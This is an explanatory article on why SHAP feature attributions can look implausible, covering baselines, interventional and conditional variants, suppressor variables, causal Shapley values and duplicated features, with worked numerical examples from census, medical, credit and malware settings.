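# Implausible feature attributions in post-hoc explanations and their effect on trust in models

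## What does SHAP compute, and when is its answer implausible?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. The usual method for tabular data is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that software computes it after training, for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. People in lending, medicine and fraud detection use it to check or justify decisions about individuals, and occasionally one of its numbers looks wrong to someone who knows the subject.

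In an experiment described in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), students looked at a model's estimate of the chance that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person the estimate was fairly low, and according to the SHAP values, the feature that lowered it most was the person's positive capital gain, the profit from selling assets such as shares. One group of students reasonably called this "quite counter-intuitive", since people who make money on shares tend to be better off. Whether they had found a flaw in the model depends on what a SHAP value measures.

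### The score and the baseline

The model in that experiment was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It used five features from a person's census record to produce a confidence score, the probability that a model assigns to its prediction. Confidence scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that predictions with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. Weerts and colleagues warn that raw scores are often not calibrated. SHAP doesn't correct this, because it divides up the score as it is. If only 25 in 100 people with a score of 0.40 turn out to be high earners, the SHAP values will still account for a score of 0.40.

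SHAP measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline, which is the model's average output over a reference set of cases. Lundberg and Lee describe the baseline as the prediction one would make without knowing any of the person's features. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the baseline and the model's score for the person.

### The Shapley formula

The rule for dividing up that distance comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Write v(S) for the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, v is the baseline, and with all of them known it is the actual score. For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

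φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the features already known. The first bracket is a weight: if one reveals the features one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature makes when it becomes known, taken over all possible orders.

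An invented model has two features, capital gain and education. Its average output is 0.30 when nothing is known about a person, 0.24 when only capital gain is known, 0.50 when only education is known, and 0.40 when both are known. The two features can become known in two orders, and SHAP gives each order a weight of one half.

| Order in which the features become known | Change from capital gain | Change from education |
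|---|---|---|
| Capital gain, then education | 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06 | 0.40 − 0.24 = +0.16 |
| Education, then capital gain | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 |
| Average, which is the SHAP value | −0.08 | +0.18 |

The two SHAP values add up to +0.10, the change from 0.30 to 0.40. The capital gain's value, −0.08, is not the change it produces in either order. Leaving the capital gain out of the complete record would raise the score by 0.10, not by the 0.08 a reader might infer from its SHAP value.

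Lundberg and Lee chose this formula because it is the only one of its kind that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, and a feature that is absent from the input must get zero. Finally, if the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whatever other features are known, its contribution must not fall. Much of the trouble with SHAP starts because the proof takes v as given. It doesn't specify how to calculate a model's output when some features are "unknown", and most models cannot run on a row with blanks in it.

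SHAP values can also be slow to calculate exactly, because the calculation requires v for every subset of the features. Five features have 32 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Weerts and colleagues used a fast exact algorithm for decision trees. For other kinds of model, software generally estimates the values from a sample.

The unit of SHAP values can also differ between models. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the values for a scikit-learn random forest are in probabilities, while those for XGBoost, another popular tree-based model, are by default in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A contribution of −0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, but lowers one of 0.05 only to 0.03. Someone who mistakes log-odds for probabilities can therefore find a contribution unreasonably large.

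### Why the baseline decides the sign

The contributions must add up to the score minus the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the contributions. If an analyst replaces the reference set in the example with one whose average output is 0.45, the person's score is still 0.40, but the contributions must add up to −0.05 instead of +0.10.

The sign of a single feature's SHAP value can flip in the same way. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the score for every $1,000 of capital gain, and a person has a gain of $2,000. Against a reference set with an average gain of $5,000, the SHAP value is 0.02 × (2 − 5) = −0.06. Against one with an average of $500, it is +0.03. A positive gain can therefore get a negative contribution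 even though the score rises with every dollar of gain. A reader who assumes a comparison with someone who has no gain will find −0.06 absurd, but that value comes from comparing the person with an average gain of $5,000.

A similar effect may explain the students' case, though a random forest is not linear and other causes could produce the same number. Capital gain is at least the kind of feature that could produce this effect. In SHAP's worked example *Census income classification with XGBoost*, capital gain changes a few predictions by a large amount, while age changes all of them by a smaller amount. Capital gain is so unevenly spread that a few very large gains can raise the average well above what a typical person with a gain reports.

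Interactions between features add to the effect. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline where both are 0, each feature gets an attribution of ½, because neither has any effect without the other. If the baseline instead has the first feature at 1 and the second at 0, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, even though the model and its output are the same.

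In consumer credit, the choice of reference point matters legally. A US lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing them with Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the bank's illustration uses a strong reference applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. They argue for using someone close to the approval threshold, since the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short. A decent but unremarkable credit history could be listed as a reason for refusal under the bank's illustration but not under their approach.

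### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Two main variants of SHAP differ in how they compute v when some features are unknown. Interventional SHAP keeps the known features at the person's own values and fills in the unknown ones from the reference data, regardless of how the two are related, so it can run the model on combinations of values that no real person has. Conditional SHAP fills in the unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. This preserves the relations in the data, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature carries information about one the model does use.

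Sarpong and Commey note that the variants agree only when the features are independent of each other. Suppose the 0.24 in the two-feature example came from the interventional variant. If people with capital gains also tend to have more education, the conditional variant would fill in higher levels of education and might produce 0.33 instead. Assuming for simplicity that the other three numbers stay the same, the SHAP value of capital gain becomes the average of +0.03 and −0.10, or −0.035, which is less than half its former size. The SHAP value of education becomes +0.135.

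Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither variant is right in general. In their view, the interventional one suits someone who wants to know how a particular model uses its inputs, and the conditional one suits a scientist who cares more about which features carry information on the outcome than about the model. This seems sensible, but it presumes that people know which variant they have, which is harder than it should be. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in the conditional way, then assumed independent features to make the calculation easier. As a result, Kernel SHAP, their method for models of any type, is defined conditionally but in practice estimates the interventional quantity, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. For tree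 models, the SHAP library now uses the interventional variant if the user supplies reference data. Otherwise it follows the paths of the training cases through the trees, which approximates the conditional variant, so two analysts can call the same function on the same model and get different kinds of answer.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of replacing missing features, using data about financial and medical risk. Replacing every missing feature with zero, which is quick and common, produced different feature rankings from the methods that draw on real data.

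### How LIME and saliency maps differ

LIME, which is older than SHAP, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME weights the copies by rules of thumb, so its attributions need not add up to the model's output. Kernel SHAP uses weights that make the same regression yield Shapley values.

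A saliency map, which researchers mostly use for images, shows how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in each pixel. It measures sensitivity at one point and uses no baseline. For the model that multiplies two features, the sensitivities at (1, 1) are 1 for each feature and 2 in total, although the output is only 1 higher than at (0, 0).

Because their definitions differ so much, attribution methods can be expected to disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found, according to Sarpong and Commey, that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. A feature's attribution may therefore look odd under one method and ordinary under another.

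### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with domain knowledge. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, whether or not that makes sense to an expert. This distinction draws heavily on *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines plausibility slightly differently, as how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property, both, or neither, as these invented cases show.

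| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The model raises the income score for people with more education, and the attribution credits education. | The model relies on postcode, but the attribution credits education, as everyone expected. |
| **Implausible** | The model lowers the score for people with a small capital gain, and the attribution for capital gain is negative. | The model barely uses marital status, but an estimate from too few samples puts it at the top. |

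Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation (the top right cell) may be the worst of the four cases when an explanation has legal consequences. Their example is a system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound sensible, but they are not guaranteed to describe the model.

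Experiments on image classifiers provide evidence that plausibility and faithfulness do not always improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several ways of training classifiers to rely less on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails or does harm in use. Two of the methods made explanations more plausible but improved their faithfulness less consistently. Another made the classifiers more robust to changes in the shortcut but made their explanations less faithful. The paper also cautions that a more faithful explanation does not show that the model relies on the right evidence, since it may accurately describe a bad model.

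There are many measures of faithfulness, and they do not agree. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. One explanation assigns the features exactly those values. Another assigns them 2, 4, 3 and 1, which greatly understates the effect of the first feature.

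Infidelity, a common criterion, compares each attribution with the change in the score when only that feature is turned off. The first explanation has an error of 0, the best possible, and the rival has an error of 25.5. The rival does better on two other criteria. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only an explanation's top two features are kept. The rival's top two leave a score of 7, while the first explanation's leave 1 because its strongest feature does little without the others. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the top two are removed, which is 15 points for the rival and 14 for the first explanation.

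Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to the explanations themselves, since a list of attributions does not come with a definite claim. No measurement error is involved. One can read the list as a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, as a ranking, or as a selection of a few features that are enough to support the prediction. They propose deciding which claim matters for the use at hand and then testing that one. Calling an implausible SHAP value "faithful" therefore means little unless one specifies what it is supposed to be faithful about.

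### Four sources of an implausible attribution

When a SHAP value conflicts with what an expert expects, the conflict has four possible causes, and more than one may apply in the same case.

The attribution method itself may produce an implausible explanation, most simply through sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same SHAP procedure twice on one refused loan application, with the same trained model and the same prediction. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length highest. The second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest, with no overlap between the two sets. The model's confidence in this prediction was high, so high confidence does not prevent such disagreement.

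An exact calculation can also mislead readers who want to know something other than what it measures. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. A loan officer could reasonably expect one of those two factors to be listed first, even though the calculation is correct.

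A sound model may be using relations among features that the expert did not consider. People tend to judge whether each feature by itself goes with a higher or lower income, but a model uses features in combination. A capital gain can indicate something different about income once education and age are known than it does alone. In the extreme case, the feature is a suppressor variable, which has no statistical association with the outcome but still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

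The model may be faulty. Suppose clerks compiling the training records had entered small capital gains mainly for people whose wages they had left out. A model trained on those records would learn to associate small gains with low income. It would score well on test data from the same office but badly on data from anywhere else. The negative SHAP value would accurately reflect the model's use of this shortcut.

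Or the expert's expectation may be mistaken. Perhaps many people who report a modest gain are retirees selling shares to live on, so a small gain does go with a low income. The students in the census experiment were taking an introductory machine learning course and had only everyday knowledge of who has capital gains. Specialists know more, but they can also be wrong about a particular population. When a SHAP value conflicts with their expectations, the value alone doesn't show whether they or the model is mistaken.

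## Why would an accurate model use a feature unrelated to the outcome?

A feature that carries no information about the outcome on its own can still improve predictions by helping a model interpret another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the same reading can be high for a young patient and ordinary for an old one. A model that uses both age and blood pressure can adjust for this, so it predicts the disease better than a model that uses blood pressure alone. Age is then a suppressor variable, because including it lets the model remove noise, in this case the variation in blood pressure that comes only from ageing.

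Suppose normal blood pressure is 110 at age 25 and rises by half a point a year to 135 at age 75, and a model's risk score is a patient's blood pressure minus the norm for their age. The average patient is 50 years old, with a reading of 122.5 and a score of 0. A 75-year-old with a reading of 135 also scores 0. Interventional SHAP, which here multiplies each feature's weight by its distance from the average, gives blood pressure +12.5 and age −12.5. A 25-year-old with the same reading scores 25, and each feature gets +12.5. To a doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages, these values seem to show that old age lowers the risk and youth raises it, but the model is correctly using age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

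### The simplest case

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. X₂ is independent of the outcome Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂, so X₁ contains the outcome with X₂ mixed in as noise. The best model adds the two features, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. This model is never wrong, although X₂ alone would be useless for predicting Y.

If Y = 3 and X₂ = 2, then X₁ = 1. If all the variables also have an average of zero, the baseline is 0. The model's output is 3, so SHAP divides a total of 3 among the features. The conditional variant also depends on how the variables are distributed. If Y and X₂ both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the average outputs are as follows.

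| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| **SHAP value of X₁** | **1** | **1.75** |
| **SHAP value of X₂** | **2** | **1.25** |

Interventional SHAP gives two thirds of the credit to X₂, the feature unrelated to the outcome, because it pairs X₂ = 2 with X₁ values from the whole reference set. Those values average zero, but cases with a high X₂ tend to have a low X₁.

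Conditional SHAP takes that relation into account. When only X₂ = 2 is known, the expected value of X₁ is −2, so the output stays at 0 and X₂ gets no credit. When X₁ comes first, the output is 0.5, because Y accounts for half of the variance in X₁. Adding X₂ then raises the output to 3, a gain of 2.5. X₂'s attribution is the average of 0 and 2.5, which is 1.25. Switching to conditional SHAP therefore reduces the suppressor's credit but doesn't remove it, because X₂ is informative about Y once X₁ is known.

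### A noisier model

Their other example is closer to real data, because even the best model makes mistakes. The outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ is the outcome plus noise, while X₂ is nothing but noise, correlated with the noise in X₁. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the two noise terms and c their correlation. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the weights of the best possible classifier, scaled so that their squares add up to 1:

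w₁ = α, w₂ = −α c s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c s₁/s₂)²)

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c s₁/s₂ is about 1.01, which makes the weights about 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of X₁, the only feature associated with the outcome. Under these assumptions, adding the suppressor raises the classifier's accuracy from about 87% with X₁ alone to about 97%.

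Looking only at the top-ranked features would not screen out a suppressor like this. Wilming and colleagues point out that its weight can be more than twice the informative feature's when c s₁/s₂ exceeds 2.

Interventional SHAP values in this model are 0.70 times X₁ and −0.71 times X₂. Conditional SHAP values are less predictable. If X₁ is 1.5 and X₂, the suppressor, is at its average of 0, interventional SHAP gives X₂ a value of 0, but conditional SHAP gives it about +0.12 of a total score of 1.05. This is because an average X₂ suggests that X₁ contains little noise, so the high X₁ probably reflects the outcome.

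### The statistical association property

An attribution method has the statistical association property if it gives non-zero importance only to features that are individually statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues regard this property as necessary but not sufficient for most practical uses of explanations, and they list methods that lack it.

| Method | What it measures |
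|---|---|
| SHAP, both variants | A feature's average effect on the output as it becomes known |
| LIME | The coefficients of a linear formula fitted around one case |
| Gradient (saliency map) | The output's sensitivity to a tiny change in a feature |
| Integrated gradients | That sensitivity, added up along a path from a baseline to the case |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition | Shares of the output, traced back through the layers of a neural network |
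| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change in the features that would reverse the decision |
| Partial dependence plot | The average output at each value of a feature |
| Permutation importance | The loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature's values |
| Pixel flipping | The loss of accuracy after removing a feature |

Removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so an explanation that assigns importance to the suppressor will pass pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness.

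A few methods give the suppressor zero attribution in the noisy model. The simplest, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. Wilming and colleagues credit these methods' success to their use of correlations in the training data, but that can't be the whole reason, because conditional SHAP uses those correlations too and still gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution.

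People tend to take this property for granted when they check an explanation against what they know. The paper that introduced LIME describes a doctor who reads that sneezing and headache contributed to a diagnosis of flu, and uses this to decide whether to trust the model. If the explanation method lacks the property, it can correctly show that the model relies on a feature the doctor rightly considers unrelated to the disease, even when the model is the best one possible. An expert's surprise at a feature is therefore not enough reason to reject a model.

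*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a clinical example. Suppose the normal level of a diagnostic marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker level for this difference. A doctor who sees sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy, or that sex affects the risk of disease. A surprising attribution is still worth investigating, because it can also come from a model that relies on a shortcut.

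The property is too strict, however, to serve as a general definition of importance. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a counterexample with two independent coin tosses and an outcome that is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it completely. A method with the property would have to give both coins zero importance, so it could not explain a model that uses them to predict the outcome perfectly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues consider such exact cancellation largely irrelevant in practice, but concede that in some image tasks the information may lie only in combinations of features.

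### Tests with known answers

Researchers test attribution methods on larger problems by generating data in which they know which features carry information. Most of these tests use images, with each pixel as a feature.

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, and trained linear classifiers to separate two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right pixels were therefore suppressors, which a classifier could use to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right, but conditional SHAP still gave substantial importance to the upper right corner on average across images. In distinguishing informative pixels from the others, LIME and permutation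 importance levelled off at a score of around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP was better but still moderate, and the Pattern method came close to perfect.

Non-linear models have the same problem. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) simulated 2,500 cases with three features: one signal plus a distractor, another signal minus the same distractor, and the distractor alone. The outcome depended on whether the two signals had the same sign. LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients all gave considerable importance to the third feature. The paper's own method, PatternLocal, gave it almost none. PatternLocal adjusts a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, using the covariances among similar training cases. However, the example relies on a looser definition of importance than the statistical association property,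 under which the first two features should also have got zero because neither is associated with the outcome on its own.

The same researchers then tested PatternLocal on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of images in which Tetris-like shapes appear against a noisy background. PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they ignore the model. The filters lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, where edges are less distinct. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such benchmarks, also links highlighting suppressors to worse explanations in these tests.

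The researchers added the suppressors in these experiments themselves, so the results show that suppressors can mislead the usual methods, but not how often they do so in practice. Haufe and colleagues believe that suppressors are widespread in real data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues are more cautious and say that the effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies a good deal between fields. Real suppressors are also unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. Suppression is worth considering as a possible cause of an odd attribution, but there is no general figure for how likely it is.

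### Adding causal context

Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that no method can reliably avoid the problem using only the data and the model, because the right interpretation depends on what causes what. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes raises glucose by 40 units, each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, and there is some random variation. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they eat.

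With the paper's figures, a patient with a glucose reading of 130 has about an 87% probability of diabetes after eating 40 grams of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 grams and 1% after 80 grams. This is because a large breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show high carbohydrate intake as lowering the chance of diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit.

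Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Learning its value creates an association between those causes even if they are otherwise unrelated. X₁ is also a collider in both two-feature models above.

Causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, keep the usual Shapley weights but change how the other features enter the calculation. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, the contribution is

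E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here E is the expected value, and do(S) means setting the features in S by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If someone forced a patient's glucose to 130, the reading would no longer reveal anything about diabetes or breakfast. Learning what the patient ate would then not change the estimated risk, so carbohydrates get zero credit. They still help to interpret the glucose reading, but glucose gets the credit for this. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero credit whenever the causal diagram implies it is independent of the outcome. In the coin example, both coins cause the outcome and can still get credit.

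In a simulation that added body mass index (BMI) and average blood sugar, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk of diabetes. cc-Shapley made it appear to raise the risk, which is consistent with medical knowledge. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with known causal relations to predict the level of one of them. A protein with a slight positive association with the target got mixed or negative ordinary Shapley values, while cc-Shapley kept the association positive.

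cc-Shapley is computationally demanding because each combination of a feature and a context requires two fitted models, and the number of contexts doubles with every added feature. The values generally no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The method also needs a causal diagram, which often takes expert knowledge to draw, so the result is not an independent check on the expert who drew it. As defined, cc-Shapley concerns the outcome rather than any particular model's output, so it can indicate that breakfast is irrelevant to diabetes, but not how a hospital's model uses that information.

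### Is SHAP meant to describe the model or the world?

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was only meant to describe the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional approach is the right way to drop features from a calculation. On this view, there is nothing wrong with giving X₂ a value of 2 in the simplest case, because the model adds X₂ to its output and X₂ is 2 above its average.

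Chen and colleagues tested this approach on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then changed as many as ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with interventional than with conditional rankings. This supports using interventional SHAP to find out what changes a model's output, but the test's design favoured it. Like interventional SHAP, the test changed features separately and ignored the relations between them. It also measured success by the model's own predictions, so it did not show that the applicants would become any more likely to repay.

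Conditional SHAP can suit questions about the world better than interventional SHAP. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and conditional SHAP ranked more of those 40 near the top. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland also favour conditional SHAP in risk management, because interventional SHAP runs the model on unrealistic combinations of features. But conditional SHAP also assigns importance to suppressors, so it isn't a reliable guide to which features are related to the outcome.

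The defender's reply answers the charge that the attribution is false. A model that adds X₂ to its output depends on X₂, and an explanation that left this out would be less faithful to the formula. The reply is weaker as a defence of how people use SHAP, because an expert can't tell from the SHAP values whether X₂ is related to the outcome. Suppose X₁ and X₂ were instead independent and the outcome were their sum. The best model would still be X₁ + X₂, and for a case with values of 1 and 2, interventional SHAP would still give 1 and 2. The model and the explanation would be the same as before, even though X₂ would now be a genuine part of the outcome.

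It is also unclear what "describing the model" means. In the original example, raising X₂ by 1 in the real world lowers X₁ by 1, so the model's output does not change, and across real cases the output is independent of X₂. The model depends on X₂ only in the sense that its output would change if X₂ changed while X₁ stayed fixed. A critic of SHAP can therefore also claim to be explaining the model. Gjølbye and colleagues, for example, base PatternLocal on an approximation of the model's output because using the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

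Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several meanings of relevance and argue that the right one depends on the question being asked. In the simplest case, X₂ is relevant under some of these meanings and irrelevant under others.

| Type of relevance | Question | Is X₂ relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the model's formula depend on X₂? | Yes |
| Marginal | Is X₂ by itself associated with the outcome? | No |
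| Conditional | Does X₂ add information once X₁ is known? | Yes |
| Predictive | Do the best possible predictions get worse without X₂? | Yes |
| Causal | Would changing X₂ change the outcome? | No |

An expert who objects to a SHAP value for X₂ is usually asking whether X₂ on its own is associated with the outcome, or whether it causes the outcome, whereas interventional SHAP measures how the model uses X₂. The difference matters when a regulator checks whether a hiring model uses an applicant's sex. A non-zero SHAP value for sex may mean that the model favours one sex, but Haufe and colleagues note that the model may instead be using sex to remove irrelevant differences between men and women from another feature. To tell which, the regulator needs to know how sex relates to the other features and to job performance.

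## How do correlation, coding and retraining change which feature gets the credit?

When two features carry much of the same information, either or both can get the credit for a prediction. Suppose a fixed model takes two inputs, X₁ and X₂, but outputs only X₁. Both features are standard normal, their correlation is 0.9, and for one person both equal 2. The baseline is 0 and that person's output is 2.

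| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₂ = 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP value of X₁** | **2** | **1.1** |
| **SHAP value of X₂** | **0** | **0.9** |

Interventional SHAP ignores the correlation and gives X₁ all the credit. Conditional SHAP takes into account that X₁ is probably close to 1.8 when X₂ is 2. Learning X₂ before X₁ therefore moves the expected output from 0 to 1.8, while learning it after X₁ changes nothing. X₂ is credited with the average of these two changes, 0.9, which is almost half of the total, even though the model never uses X₂.

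Janzing and colleagues give a similar example in which two yes/no features always agree and the model uses only one of them, but the unused feature gets exactly half the credit. They consider this a flaw because changing that feature alone would not change the output.

There is also a case for giving X₂ credit. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where a lender's model uses a feature such as an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If X₁ is neighbourhood and X₂ is race, interventional SHAP gives race zero, while the 0.9 from conditional SHAP shows that the model's decisions follow race closely. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also counts the ability to reveal hidden dependencies as an advantage of conditional values. But the 0.9 does not show whether the model uses race directly, because interventional SHAP would give the same values, 1.1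 and 0.9, for a model that uses both features and outputs 0.55X₁ + 0.45X₂.

Some software that approximates conditional SHAP does not credit unused features. Kumar and colleagues point out that the method for tree models that follows the paths of the training cases has no information about features outside the trees. X₂ gets zero credit if no tree splits on it.

### Impossible combinations of values

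Interventional SHAP avoids crediting X₂, but it has to run the model on unrealistic cases. To calculate the average output when only X₂ = 2 is known, it pairs that value with every X₁ in the reference data, including values such as −2. With a correlation of 0.9, that is almost nine standard deviations below the X₁ expected when X₂ = 2. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such artificial points next to the training data for two correlated features. Some combinations are impossible. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two, where replacing one of the three values almost always breaks the multiplication.

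This does no harm if the model is simply X₁, because that formula works the same way everywhere, but a model that learned from data may behave arbitrarily where it had none. Suppose two hospital models use age and weight to estimate the chance that an emergency patient will need admission. Half the patients in the reference data are toddlers weighing 12 kg, and half are adults weighing 80 kg.

| Patient | Model A | Model B |
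|---|---|---|
| Toddler, 12 kg | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Adult, 80 kg | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Adult, 12 kg (not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Toddler, 80 kg (not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The models agree on every real patient, so no test on real patients could tell them apart. For a real toddler, interventional SHAP gives age and weight −0.05 each under model A, but gives age +0.15 and weight −0.25 under model B. A doctor would take the +0.15 to mean that being a toddler makes admission more likely, although model B gives toddlers a lower chance of admission than adults. The whole difference in attributions comes from model B's output for an 80 kg toddler. Conditional SHAP never uses that output, so it gives each feature −0.05 under both models.

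Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the variants a "catch-22". Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients, but someone has to estimate how the features depend on each other for every subset of features, and errors in those estimates affect the explanation.

### Duplicate features and the malware study

Both problems arise in malware detection, where the features all describe the same file. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) studies models that classify Windows programs from features such as byte frequencies, text strings and file headers. Malware writers often compress or encrypt a program to hide its code, which changes many of these features at once. The paper proves four results about SHAP when features depend on each other.

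| Result | SHAP variant | Evidence beyond the proof |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP runs the model on mixtures of files that do not follow the distribution of real files. | Interventional | Measured dependence among features |
| If a feature has exact duplicates, all the copies share its credit equally. | Conditional | An experiment with added duplicates |
| An unused feature gets credit if it helps to predict a used one. | Conditional | Measured dependence among features |
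| The sign of an unused feature's SHAP value can reverse when the data change. | Conditional | No direct test |

The example with X₁ and X₂ illustrates the last two results. Knowing X₂, the unused feature, changes the expected output by 1.8, and X₂ gets half of that change, or 0.9. If the correlation were −0.9 in another dataset, X₂ = 2 would suggest that X₁ is about −1.8. The SHAP value of X₂ would then be −0.9 and that of X₁ would be 2.9, even though the model, the person's values and the output of 2 would not change.

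The result about duplicates follows from the order in which features become known. The first copy reveals everything the others contain, so it gets all the credit in that order. With m copies, each comes first in 1/m of the orders and so gets 1/m of the credit.

Kumar and colleagues show that duplicating a feature can also change the credit of an unrelated feature. In the conditional version of the earlier census example, capital gain got −0.035 and education +0.135. After an exact copy of education is added under another name, capital gain gets −0.057 and the two education columns get +0.078 each. Capital gain now looks about 60% more harmful to the person's score, even though the predictions are the same. The copy makes education more likely to become known before capital gain, and capital gain lowers the score only when education is already known.

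Mohseni and colleagues tested the effect of duplicates on EMBER-2018, a public malware dataset. In one test they paired 20 features with exact copies. The total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% the proof predicts. They also varied the number of duplicates up to 100. With LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, the originals lost 44.6% on average. The results with XGBoost were erratic, with a mean loss of 37.9% and a median of 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80%, while in a few cases the originals gained attribution.

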